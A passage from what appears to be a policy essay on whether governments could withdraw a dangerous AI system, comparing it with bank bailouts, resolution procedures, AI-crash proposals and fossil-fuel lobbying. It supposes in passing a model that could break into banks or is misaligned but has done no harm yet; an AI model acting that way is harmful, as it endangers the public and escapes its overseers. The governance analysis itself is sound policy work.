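Leicht's first reason is based on the number of people who work for AI developers, but far more people work for businesses that use AI. If a government shut down a model that hospitals used to schedule operations, patients and nurses would complain on the evening news, and OpenAI would have little need to object publicly. Three-quarters of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but a minister could give in to the hospitals without defending those leaders.

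Disliking AI has not stopped people from using it. A March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51 percent had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, in a year when use rose and opinions of AI worsened. A poll that measures only dislike will therefore miss some people who would object to a withdrawal.

The strength of the reply depends on whether substitutes are available. Hospitals that can switch vendors within days have little reason to ask the government to lift a withdrawal order. But if the order covers every vendor, they may lobby alongside companies that most of their patients distrust.

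## The view that rules made in advance decide the outcome

On a third view, the outcome depends more on advance preparation and the legal powers officials hold at the time than on the size of the coalition opposing withdrawal. For example, a hospital can switch AI vendors within days only if its contract permits the switch, its staff know the second model, and the second vendor has spare computing capacity. A government that has made such preparations can switch a system off and keep the hospitals open, but one that hasn't may give in even to a weak coalition because it has nothing to offer the hospitals instead.

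In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make a general case for preparing. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate far more powerful systems in case these arrive. Bullock (2026) contrasts this with industry self-regulation and with precautionary rules that would hold models back until developers proved them safe. Ramzanali reaches a similar conclusion from the 2008 crash. Congress wrote the Dodd-Frank Act, its main financial reform, in a hurry, and the largest American banks are now bigger than before the crisis. Ramzanali thinks rushed legislators shelve reforms that take time to work out, so they should debate these reforms before an AI crash.

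### Who can order a stop

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from cases in which nobody stopped a harmful system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models from different laboratories to code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and analysed 1,213 of them. In about 80 percent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents that act on their own through other software.

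Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, also surveyed forty laws and other instruments for governing AI. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may restart. These findings are consistent with the view but don't prove it, because they don't show how often people had the authority and means to stop a system but gave in to pressure.

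Without a law on stopping AI, officials can still act, but only with the powers that older laws give them. In June 2026, the US government used export-control powers to get two Anthropic models taken out of use. Those powers fitted badly. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government later missed its own deadline for a framework to prevent such crises, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

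People who can stop something may not do it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell on an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

Rules made in advance can also favour the developer. OpenAI has proposed a framework that would require CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, to evaluate new models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. An official who later objected to a model released under this framework would have to explain why the government's own rules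 had allowed it.

People who expect dependence to protect AI can reasonably reply that companies also lobby over these rules, and have years to do it, so a rule written in calm times may not last until an emergency. Scherer says that Congress significantly weakened Dodd-Frank before passing it, and that both Trump administrations curtailed it afterwards.

### How a bank fails over a weekend

In an ordinary bankruptcy, a court protects a company's assets from its creditors while everyone works out who gets what, which can take years. A bank's customers can't wait that long for their money, because they need it to pay their rent. Governments therefore have a separate procedure for banks, called resolution.

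The largest American banks must file resolution plans, often called living wills, in which they identify the operations the economy depends on and explain how to keep them going while the rest of the bank closes. Regulators can reject a plan they don't find credible.

When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes it over, often on a Friday. If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank, a temporary institution that takes the deposits and the useful business and opens on Monday. The law stops most of the failed bank's suppliers and trading partners from cancelling their contracts just because it has failed. Insured depositors lose nothing. Shareholders stay with the old company and lose their money first, followed by its unsecured creditors.

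The FDIC seized Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023, kept it running through a bridge bank, and sold the business to First Citizens about two weeks later. But two days after the seizure, regulators promised to cover every deposit, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit. Scherer blames pressure from the bank's wealthy clients and puts the FDIC's loss at an estimated $20 billion. The procedures set up in advance kept payments moving and wiped out the shareholders, but regulators abandoned the limit on deposit coverage, and promises not to rescue anyone are generally hard to keep in a crisis.

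### What an AI version would have to do

Scherer sees no need for special treatment of AI companies, because "tech companies are not banks". These companies don't hold the money that people use to pay bills, and bankruptcy can be fast when a government prepares it. General Motors and Chrysler went through it in weeks, with federal loans to keep them operating. The argument is persuasive about the financial system, but an insurer that processes claims with a bankrupt developer's model would still need a way to process them right away.

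It is also unclear how a bankruptcy court would handle the developer. When an ordinary software company fails, a buyer takes over its code and contracts through a familiar process. An AI company raises questions that neither Congress nor the courts have answered, according to Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*. Its own code and data may be hard to separate from licensed components and other companies' infrastructure, as Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* notes that model weights are usually protected only as trade secrets, if the law protects them at all. That protection depends on how well the company guarded them, and companies in distress have often cut their security. A dangerous model may therefore be easier to steal from a developer that is running out of money.

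If the model itself is dangerous, the government could not copy the bank procedure in full, because a bridge bank keeps the failed bank's operations going and an AI equivalent would soon have the model running again. The AI bridge institution should take over the customers, contracts and computers, but keep the model's weights locked away.

Anyone setting rules in advance for withdrawing an AI system would first need to know how long each customer could manage without it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes how British financial regulators already ask firms a version of this question. Firms must identify their important business services, set the longest disruption each could tolerate, and map what each depends on. They must then show that they could stay within those limits in a severe but plausible scenario. The same requirements apply whether a service depends on a database or an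 AI model. If AI customers everywhere did this, officials would have some basis for judging a company's warning that a three-day shutdown would be a disaster.

A bridge institution would also have to take over customers' contracts. A contract might name one model, fix its price and restrict where data can go, so the institution would need the power to substitute another vendor's model on similar terms. Law360's *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt* (2026) reports that some lawyers are already asking whether to class AI vendors as utilities or critical vendors. A utility generally can't cut off a customer just because the customer has gone bankrupt. Utility status would therefore help a bankrupt hospital keep an AI service, but it wouldn't help a hospital whose model the government had banned.

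Computing capacity may be the hardest part to arrange quickly. If a large vendor's customers all moved to its rivals, the rivals would need more chips, and many suitable ones would sit idle in data centres that the first vendor had leased. A bridge institution could re-let that capacity to the rivals within days if the leases allowed it. Otherwise the substitute models might be available but too slow to use.

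Some users would need a fallback with no AI in it, because the replacement model might share the fault. Perez recommends such fallbacks in case a stop fails, and a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. Perez would also give authorities access to the evidence they need and let them order a stop at the infrastructure level, which would presumably include the cloud companies that run the model. A government with only some of this would still be better off. For example, a list of critical users and how long an outage each could tolerate would help it decide whom to move first.

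### Four plans for an AI crash

Nobody has designed a complete procedure of this kind for AI. Four proposals address what governments should do if the industry crashes, and they differ most over what deserves saving.

Scherer would save the least. Failing companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy, and public help would go to retirees, electricity customers and others hurt by the crash. Scherer would have regulators stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or smaller cloud companies in a fire sale, and would treat cloud computing as a utility, owned separately from AI development.

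The AI Now Institute, a research group where Myers West works, wants Congress to rule out bailing out AI firms in advance. Its report *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that a bailout has already begun, through federal investment in AI companies, tax credits for data centres and a $1 billion loan to reopen a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft. But the institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and some of these measures look more like help for a growing industry. It wants Congress to repeal many of the subsidies and to "message clearly" that failed AI firms will not be rescued. Such a message would not be legally binding, and a later Congress could change even a statute.

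Ramzanali's plan proposes the most new rules and institutions. Besides creating the public cloud, it would forbid companies that develop AI from owning data centres or chip businesses, much as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial from investment banks. Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud, and OpenAI would have to give up its stakes in AMD and CoreWeave. Ramzanali also suggests requiring models to be interoperable, so that customers can switch between them more easily, and creating an agency to regulate digital markets.

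*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposes that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. The government would run research and product development like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. Local or regional utilities would own the computing infrastructure and charge regulated fees. Schneier and Sanders think the products do a lot of good even if the companies never make money, but Scherer doubts that the products do much good.

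All four plans would take effect only after a financial failure, and Ramzanali expressly excludes national security incidents. But a profitable company can produce a dangerous model, and then plans that depend on a crash would never start. Any part meant to help in an emergency would have to be in force beforehand.

| Proposal | What would happen to a failed company | What would happen to its models | Likely effect on an emergency switch-off |
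|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer | Ordinary bankruptcy | Sold, though not to the technology giants | Small, and a sale might restart the system |
| AI Now Institute | No federal rescue | No specific plan | Mixed, since a company with no hope of help may resist harder |
| Ramzanali | No rescue, or relief in exchange for public benefits | Easier to replace, and separate from the data centres | Helpful, if the reforms come first |
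| Schneier and Sanders | Public ownership | Kept in service | Direct control for the government, which would also have a reason not to use it |

### Which parts would help to stop a dangerous system

Interoperability would probably help most, because customers have less reason to fight for a model they can easily replace. It would not help them if the order covered every model, though the public cloud might help a little in that case. Ramzanali intends the cloud mainly for research, but a government could reserve some of it for hospitals and emergency services to run simpler software or an older model that nobody considered dangerous.

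Separate ownership of clouds and models would change who has to carry out an order to withdraw a model. At present, Google would have to switch off its own model in its own data centres. An independent cloud company would lose a customer's fees, but it would have no stake in the customer's survival and could sell the computing capacity to someone else. Treating models or clouds as utilities is riskier. Ramzanali wants both to serve customers without discrimination. A developer might use that rule to challenge a cloud company that had cut off its model, unless the law made an exception for safety.

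In the United States, filing for bankruptcy halts most claims against an AI company, but regulators can still enforce public-safety rules. Without such a rule, a judge would not normally order a system shut down. The people running the bankruptcy also have to recover what they can for creditors, which gives them a reason to sell the model's weights. A law on dangerous models would therefore need to ban such sales explicitly.

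A firm refusal to rescue AI companies could make it more difficult to switch off their systems. A developer that owes billions for computing it can't use, and expects no help, might not survive a month without its main product. It would fight the order much harder than a company that expected a loan to cover the gap. The refusal might still be right, because developers who expect no rescue may borrow less. But a government that wants quick obedience may need to treat a company that stops on request differently from one that ran out of money, perhaps by paying some of the losses from stopping.

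### Whether the state would defend what it owned

A government that owned the laboratories could order a shutdown without going to court, and it would have no share price to protect. Schneier and Sanders expect public ownership to replace competing training runs with scientific cooperation. A laboratory funded by Congress could lose its customers for a month without going bankrupt. The computing utilities would be in a weaker position because they would rely on fees, but they could keep earning by running another model.

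However, Schneier and Sanders want public ownership because the companies are "too valuable to let die". An agency created to keep a service available would naturally defend it, because its staff would have careers in it and ministers would get the blame for an outage. The public might also be more sympathetic to the agency than to OpenAI. Data & Society (2026) already describes the federal government as coordinating the AI market by opening markets, buying stakes in important firms and reducing the risk of building data centres. Nationalisation would go much further in the same direction.

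Nuclear power is a useful precedent. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics complained that the promotion interfered with the regulation. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the safety work to a separate regulator. A public AI laboratory would need the same division from the start. The agency with the power to order a shutdown would have to be one that did not run the models and would not lose its budget when one was switched off.

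## Do governments rescue what they cannot do without? The record of bank bailouts

Governments have many times had to decide what to do about a failing bank, usually within a weekend. They have mostly shown rescue bias, the tendency to prop up an indispensable institution in a crisis instead of letting it stop operating. If they treat AI the same way, officials who learn that a widely used model is dangerous may first look for a way to keep it running.

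### Why a promise not to rescue is hard to keep

Suppose a government has promised never to rescue a bank, but rescuing a failing one would cost the public 50 and letting it collapse would cost 200 (the numbers are invented). By the time the bank fails, it has already taken its risks, and keeping the promise would cost an extra 150, so the government rescues it. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best policy to announce beforehand is not the best one to carry out afterwards.

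The bank's owners can make the same calculation in advance. Suppose a careful plan would earn them 10 for certain, while a risky plan would earn them 15 nine times out of ten but lose 50 and bring down the bank the tenth time. If the owners bear that loss, the risky plan earns them 8.5 on average, so they stay careful. If they expect the government to cover it, the risky plan earns them 13.5, so they take the risk. The public then pays 5 on average, and the owners and the public together end up with 8.5 instead of the 10 that the careful plan would have earned.

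A government can save a bank and still let its owners lose everything, which makes owners more careful. But lenders who expect to get their money back will keep lending cheaply to risky banks, so making owners bear losses removes only part of the moral hazard.

For an AI system, the calculation must also include the expected harm of leaving a dangerous system on. Suppose the failing firm runs an AI system that would do 1,000 of harm if it were dangerous and stayed in use. The expected loss from keeping the firm and the system going is now 50 plus 1,000 times the probability that the system is dangerous. The loss from letting both stop is still 200. The two are equal at a probability of 15 percent. An official who puts the probability at 10 percent expects a loss of 150 from keeping the system on, and so keeps it on, while one who puts it at 20 percent expects a loss of 250 and switches it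 off.

A company that wants to keep its system running therefore only has to persuade officials that the danger is nearer 10 percent than 20, not prove the system safe. In the first days of an emergency, hardly anyone will have the evidence to say which figure is right. The threshold falls when the possible harm is greater or stopping costs less. If the possible harm were 10,000, a probability of 1.5 percent would justify stopping. If good substitutes cut the cost of stopping from 200 to 100, the threshold would fall from 15 percent to 5. Officials can also wait for better evidence, which is tempting because one more day seems to do little harm.

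### What governments saved, from 1984 to 2023

In May 1984 large depositors, many of them foreign, pulled their money out of Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, but the FDIC promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, and later took a stake of about 80 percent in the bank's parent company. Top managers lost their jobs and shareholders eventually lost nearly everything. That September the official who supervised national banks told Congress, in effect, that regulators would not let the eleven largest banks fail. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, found that shares in the banks thought to be on the list gained on the news while shares in other banks lost value, so investors evidently thought the protection was worth money.

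The government did let Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, go bankrupt on Monday 15 September 2008. Officials have said that Lehman lacked the collateral they needed to lend to it legally. The economist Laurence Ball disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), and argues that fear of a political backlash against bailouts played a part. But the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had sold protection against losses to many large banks, in return for almost 80 percent of the company. Lehman's collapse had also caused losses at a money market fund, which savers treat much like a bank account. Savers rushed to withdraw their money from similar funds, and by Friday the Treasury had guaranteed the funds.

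The Treasury then asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad assets from banks. On 29 September, five weeks before an election, the House of Representatives rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205. The main index of American shares fell almost 9 percent that day. The Senate added tax breaks and a higher limit on deposit insurance, and the House passed the new version on 3 October by 263 votes to 171.

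In *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis*, Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi (2010) studied this vote and another on a July 2008 law to help struggling homeowners. They matched each representative's votes to mortgage defaults in the district and to campaign contributions. Representatives who had received more money from the financial industry were more likely to vote for the bank rescue. Those from districts where defaults had risen sharply were more likely to vote for the homeowners' law, especially if they held competitive seats. Conservative members responded less to either pressure. The study doesn't show that contributions bought votes, because the industry may have given money to people who already agreed with it.

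The bank rescue was very unpopular, which helped defeat it in the first House vote but delayed the money by only four days. Leicht expects public dislike of AI to prevent a bailout. That may be true if a crash unfolds slowly, but it may not be if share prices fall by 9 percent in an afternoon.

Congress's refusal had even less effect on the carmakers. In December 2008 the Senate blocked a bill to lend to General Motors and Chrysler. President Bush lent them $17.4 billion anyway, out of the money Congress had approved for the financial rescue. The Obama administration put both companies through bankruptcy the next year. Their old owners lost their entire investment and many creditors took heavy losses, but most of the factories kept running.

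Governments then tried to make rescues unnecessary. They made large banks file resolution plans and hold more capital to absorb losses. A 2021 evaluation of these reforms by the Financial Stability Board, a body of regulators from the major economies, found that the largest banks in advanced economies had roughly doubled their capital ratios since 2011. It also saw signs that investors were counting less on rescues, although obstacles to closing a big bank remained. No global bank had yet failed under the new rules, so the evaluation could not examine how they worked in such a failure.

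In March 2023 Credit Suisse lost its customers' confidence, and the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to a rival, UBS, over a weekend, with public guarantees and emergency loans. They had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse and chose not to use it. The same month, American regulators protected all the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and the smaller Signature Bank, though neither had been listed as a bank the world economy could not do without. Officials decided during the crisis that these banks' depositors were too important to lose money.

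| Case | Owners | Creditors | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | Lost nearly everything | Paid in full | Continued |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Lost everything | Lost heavily | Mostly stopped, though Barclays bought the main US business |
| AIG, 2008 | Kept about a fifth of the company | Paid in full | Continued |
| Large banks that took public capital, 2008 | Kept their shares, at much lower prices | Paid in full | Continued |
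| General Motors and Chrysler, 2009 | Lost everything | Many took losses | Mostly continued |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Lost everything | Depositors paid in full, bondholders not | Continued |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Received about 3 billion francs | Most paid, but holders of one class of bonds lost 16 billion francs | Continued under UBS |

Governments were often willing to let bank owners lose everything, and sometimes creditors too. They let the service stop only once, and many officials later considered that a mistake. This is a bad sign for an emergency reversal, which would require the government to stop the service itself.

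### How governments put off closing a bank

The closest equivalent in banking to withdrawing an AI system is a government closing or seizing a failing bank. In *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005), Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç followed large private banks in 21 emerging markets through the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or revoke its licence before an election than after one. The pattern held when Brown and Dinç allowed for the state of the economy and each bank's condition.

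Officials might delay shutting down an AI system for the same reason. The evidence comes from countries where bank supervisors often had little protection from politicians, so the effect might be weaker elsewhere. But no country yet has an AI regulator with the independence of a central bank, and the decision would probably fall to politicians.

Governments also find it harder to close one bank when others are in trouble. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer (2007) explain why with a mathematical model in *Too Many to Fail*. When one bank fails, a healthy bank can buy it. When many fail together, the healthy banks can't afford them all, and it is better for the government to rescue some. This gives banks a reason to make the same investments as each other, because a bank is more likely to be rescued if others fail with it. The incentive is strongest for small banks, which nobody would rescue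 if they failed alone. In line with the model, Brown and Dinç (2011) later found that governments in the same 21 countries were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak.

AI developers could face the same effect because they share suppliers and investors. If a shock hit several at once, Sacks's point that others would replace a failed company would no longer hold, and the US government would be under far more pressure to help. If rival models shared a flaw, withdrawing them would be more disruptive just when it was most urgent.

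### Washington's promise to the AI companies

In November 2025, the White House made its own promise not to bail out AI companies, after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, endorsed a federal "backstop" to help the company borrow for its expansion. Friar withdrew the remark less than a day later, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not need or seek a bailout. But according to Quartz, Senator Warren pointed out in a letter to the White House that OpenAI had been asking for loan guarantees as recently as 27 October. A guarantee lets a company borrow cheaply because the public covers the loss if it can't repay. The same arrangement made the risky plan attractive in the example above. No big AI company was close to failing at the time, so the White House risked nothing by refusing.

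By the autumn of 2026 the question had become more pressing, and Democrats were trying to make the refusal to rescue AI companies firmer. On 28 October Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters presented a House resolution against bailing out these companies or the financial firms exposed to them. Casar (2026) opposes using any of the tools that officials used in 2008, including emergency lending by the Federal Reserve, debt guarantees and direct capital injections. Insolvent AI companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) relays a report that Senator Schiff would introduce a similar measure in the Senate. The idea also has some appeal on the right. *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Bolt, 2026) urges Republicans to adopt it.

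Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that Obama's administration was hampered by the belief that he had rescued the bankers and left everyone else to cope. They want Democrats to avoid repeating this. A party that had campaigned on a promise to refuse a rescue would find it embarrassing to vote for one, which makes the promise a little more credible.

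Still, the House measure is nonbinding, as Luckey (2026) notes in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, and the carmakers' loans show that a president may find the money without a new vote. The measure also concerns only companies that are insolvent or close to it, so it would not cover everything its supporters dislike. Help can come earlier and under another name. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) object to benefits for the AI sector in a bill about permits and jobs.

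### The rescue of Nvidia's chief executive

The White House's resolve was tested in November 2026, though nobody was asking for public money. Jensen Huang, who had led the chipmaker Nvidia since co-founding it, resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. By the end of the following week, the Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year (Tangermann, 2026, *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting*). President Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Huang. They had said days earlier that they did not intend to, but they did so on 23 November, and Nvidia's shares opened 33 percent higher (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump has since said that the intervention prevented a market collapse (Casiano and Sorace, 2026, *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by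 pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*).

The headline of Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) calls Trump's effort to get Jensen Huang back at Nvidia the AI industry's first government bailout. "Bailout" is a stretch, since Trump used only influence, and Nvidia had an interim chief executive who could presumably have kept supplying chips. Some of Trump's reasons also had little to do with rescue bias. In *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (2026), Madhani and Rugaber report that he feared a Chinese firm might hire Huang and thought an affair was a poor reason to lose one's company. Trump's disclosed holdings in Nvidia were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025.

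The handling of the security question is more relevant to a withdrawal. Mollman reports in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that Nvidia said it was confident, based on input from senior levels of the government, that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Several congressional inquiries were still open, and so was a criminal investigation into possible export violations involving the firm where the businesswoman had worked. The assurance may well have been correct, but it came from an administration whose president badly wanted share prices to recover. In an AI emergency, the officials who estimate the danger might be just as worried about how a withdrawal would affect the market, which would give them a motive to put the risk at 10 percent when the evidence would also support 20.

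### Help that needs no vote

The public could bear some of the losses from an AI crash without any decision in Washington. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, describes how private credit companies, which lend outside the banking system, have become important owners of AI-related assets. Many belong to private equity groups that also own life insurers, and Dayen argues that the groups unload their bad loans onto these insurers. When a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, usually up to a fixed limit for each person. Other insurers finance the funds, and many states let them deduct some of what they contribute from their taxes.

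This rescues savers, which is easier to defend than rescuing OpenAI, and it would not keep any AI system running. But it weakens one source of caution, because an insurer's customers have less reason to ask what it has lent money for if someone else will pay them when the loans go bad. It also gives state governments and healthy insurers a reason to worry about any withdrawal large enough to leave data centre rents unpaid.

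Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that governments also act as insurers of last resort after accidents, because they can't credibly promise to abandon a critical industry or the victims of a disaster. They often charge nothing for this protection, and companies that expect it have less reason to be careful, a problem insurance economists call charity hazard.

Trout thinks the problem arises for AI only if two conditions hold. First, the possible disasters must be large enough to force an emergency response, which Trout considers true until researchers can rule out the worst risks. Second, the government must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that it would prop the industry up afterwards, which Trout thinks is becoming more likely. Besides a bailout, the help could be favourable loans or contracts, relief for victims, or publicly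 funded emergency clean-up.

Trout's remedy is to make leading developers buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a specialised insurer that they own together. The developers would pay for some of the risk in advance, and an insurer that could face a huge claim would want to inspect their precautions. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and so belongs to the industry that would benefit, though according to the article the company did not fund the research.

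The article also contains some evidence against a strong charity hazard. Trout's brief look at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests that the companies responsible received little public charity, although they relied on the government's emergency services. A disaster is also less likely to end in a bailout if it provokes tough new regulation. In an emergency reversal, the government would already be acting against the company's product, so the company could not assume it would get help.

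### A rescue that stops the service

No government in the bank cases saved a firm while shutting down its service, a combination that matters for AI. Doing so would make little sense for a bank, but an AI developer could survive for weeks with its main model switched off if someone covered its bills.

In the worked example, letting both the firm and the system stop costs 200. Of that, 120 might be financial damage, such as unpaid loans and falling share prices, and 80 the loss of the service itself. If the government spent 50 to keep the firm solvent and switched the system off, it would avoid the financial damage and lose only the service, for a total of 130. Leaving the system on would still cost 50 plus the expected harm. Switching it off would therefore cost less once the probability of danger exceeded 8 percent, compared with 15 percent when the firm had to fail if the system was switched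 off.

Rescue bias could make a switch-off easier if officials aimed the rescue at the firm and not at its service. They would have to do this deliberately, because bank rescues have taught them to reopen the business by Monday. The 80 from loss of service would also remain, since no loan to the developer can restore a hospital's scheduling system. If loss of service made up 180 of the 200 and financial damage only 20, saving the firm would cost more than the damage it prevented, and the threshold would stay at 15 percent. A rescue fund could therefore ease an emergency reversal more if people mainly fear losing the company than if they mainly fear losing what it runs.

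## Do concentrated losers defeat diffuse winners? The record of fossil fuels

Officials who rescued banks mostly feared what would happen if the banks stopped operating. But a harmful industry can also survive because the people who would lose from closing it are better organised than the people who would gain. The usual example is fossil fuels, which still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy after decades of climate warnings. If AI followed the same pattern, a few companies could keep a dangerous system running against the interests of nearly everyone else.

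### Why ten firms can beat 100 million people

The economist Mancur Olson explained the pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a policy would cost ten firms $1 billion each and give 100 million people $200 each. The public would gain $20 billion, twice what the firms would lose. Suppose also that every $10 million spent campaigning for or against the policy shifts its chance of passing by two percentage points. A firm that spends $10 million against it saves itself $20 million on average, so it comes out ahead even if the other nine do nothing. A citizen who gives $50 to the campaign for it raises its chance of passing by 0.00001 percentage points. That is worth $2,000 to the public as a whole but only two-thousandths of a cent to the giver, who would get the $200 anyway if the policy passed.

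Olson concluded that self-interested people will not act for their common good "unless the number of individuals in a group is quite small" or they have another reason, such as a benefit reserved for members. In small groups, the biggest member often contributes more than its share, which Olson (2008), in *collective action*, calls the "exploitation of the great by the small". In the AI industry, the largest developers might pay for a campaign that protects hundreds of smaller firms.

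Many people do give to causes that barely benefit them. Ostrom, a political scientist, notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". She disputes it with evidence that many people contribute when they expect others to. Even so, a group of 100 million people is much harder to organize than a group of ten.

Another political scientist, James Q. Wilson, thought that industry wins less often than this suggests. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test the theory that regulated firms capture their regulators, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. In the resulting book, he also developed his earlier scheme for sorting policies by whether a few people or many bear the costs and receive the benefits. The existing policies in the table come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, and the last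 column applies the scheme to AI.

| Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's name for it | Example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications | Publishers and developers fighting over copyright |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing tax loopholes | Withdrawing one developer's dangerous model |
| Many | A few | Client politics | River and harbour projects | Tax breaks for data centres |
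| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases | Withdrawing every general-purpose model |

Wilson thought a policy that hurts a few and helps many can pass if a skilled campaigner rouses the public, as Ralph Nader did over car safety in the 1960s. The last row fits awkwardly because an order against every model would ruin a few developers and inconvenience millions of users. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, stresses that Wilson was classifying changes in policy. The same AI system can therefore belong in one row when a government buys it and another when the government withdraws it.

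People may also oppose a change because they can't tell whether they will be among the winners. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* how this uncertainty can defeat a policy that would benefit most voters. Suppose 100 voters face a reform that would give 51 of them $5 each and cost the other 49 $1 each. If everyone knew who would gain, it would pass. But if 49 voters know they will gain and the other 51 know only that two of them will, each of the 51 expects to lose about 76 cents, so they vote the reform down.

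A withdrawal has this problem in an extreme form. A hospital that loses its scheduling system notices within hours, but people the system would have harmed may never learn that the withdrawal protected them. However, Fernandez and Rodrik also found that business groups in countries such as South Korea and Taiwan opposed trade reforms imposed by authoritarian governments, then became the reforms' strongest defenders once they saw who had gained. If a government orders a withdrawal first and defends it afterwards, opposition might similarly fade, at least among customers who find that another model works as well.

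### How fossil fuels became hard to give up

Gregory Unruh (2000) coined the term carbon lock-in for the way technologies and institutions that grow up together protect each other. In *Understanding Carbon Lock-in*, Unruh gives the example of American roads. Petrol taxes paid for highways, which encouraged more driving, which raised more tax for highways. Carmakers, road builders, engineering schools and government departments all came to depend on the arrangement. In a sequel two years later, Unruh argued that such a system probably needs a push from outside to escape lock-in. For AI, that push could come from the discovery that a model was dangerous.

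In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, 2019) used share prices to estimate which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill, then compared this with their lobbying. Companies on both sides spent more than $700 million in total, but the expected losers' lobbying was more effective. The paper estimates that lobbying cut the bill's chances by 13 percentage points. That is a large effect on a single bill, though other causes, such as the deep recession, may also have contributed to its failure.

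Companies lobbied for the bill because climate policy creates wealthy winners as well as losers. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale 2021) describes a conflict between owners of assets that climate policy devalues, such as oil fields and coal plants, and owners of assets that climate change itself devalues, such as beach houses and farms. Either side may be fighting for its livelihood. The balance shifts as the climate warms or policy tightens, because groups that lose wealth also lose political power, and groups that come under threat start to organise.

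A dangerous AI system would threaten some people's assets too. If a model could break into banks, the banks would have strong reason to want it switched off, and they are at least as well connected in Washington as any AI company. The public would have a rich and organised ally. Such an ally would be harder to find if the danger was vague or fell on everyone equally, as it might if a model was misaligned but had not yet done any harm.

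The owners of threatened fossil-fuel assets are a surprisingly large group. In *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*, Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues (2022) traced the ownership of oil and gas fields through a network of 1.8 million companies and calculated that a plausible change in what investors expect from climate policy would wipe out more than $1 trillion of future profits. Most of the loss would fall on private investors in rich countries, partly through their pension funds. In a 2023 study, Semieniuk and other colleagues found that the richest tenth of Americans would bear about two-thirds of the American losses, but would lose less than 1 percent of their wealth. Few people lobby politicians over a loss that small, and most of the resistance comes from companies and governments that depend on oil.

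AI companies make up a larger share of the American stock market than oil companies do, so an order to withdraw a whole class of AI systems could cost savers much more than 1 percent. Shareholders who would ignore a fall in oil shares might not ignore a loss that large. An order to withdraw one version of a model would probably cost most of them very little.

### Cases in which the public won

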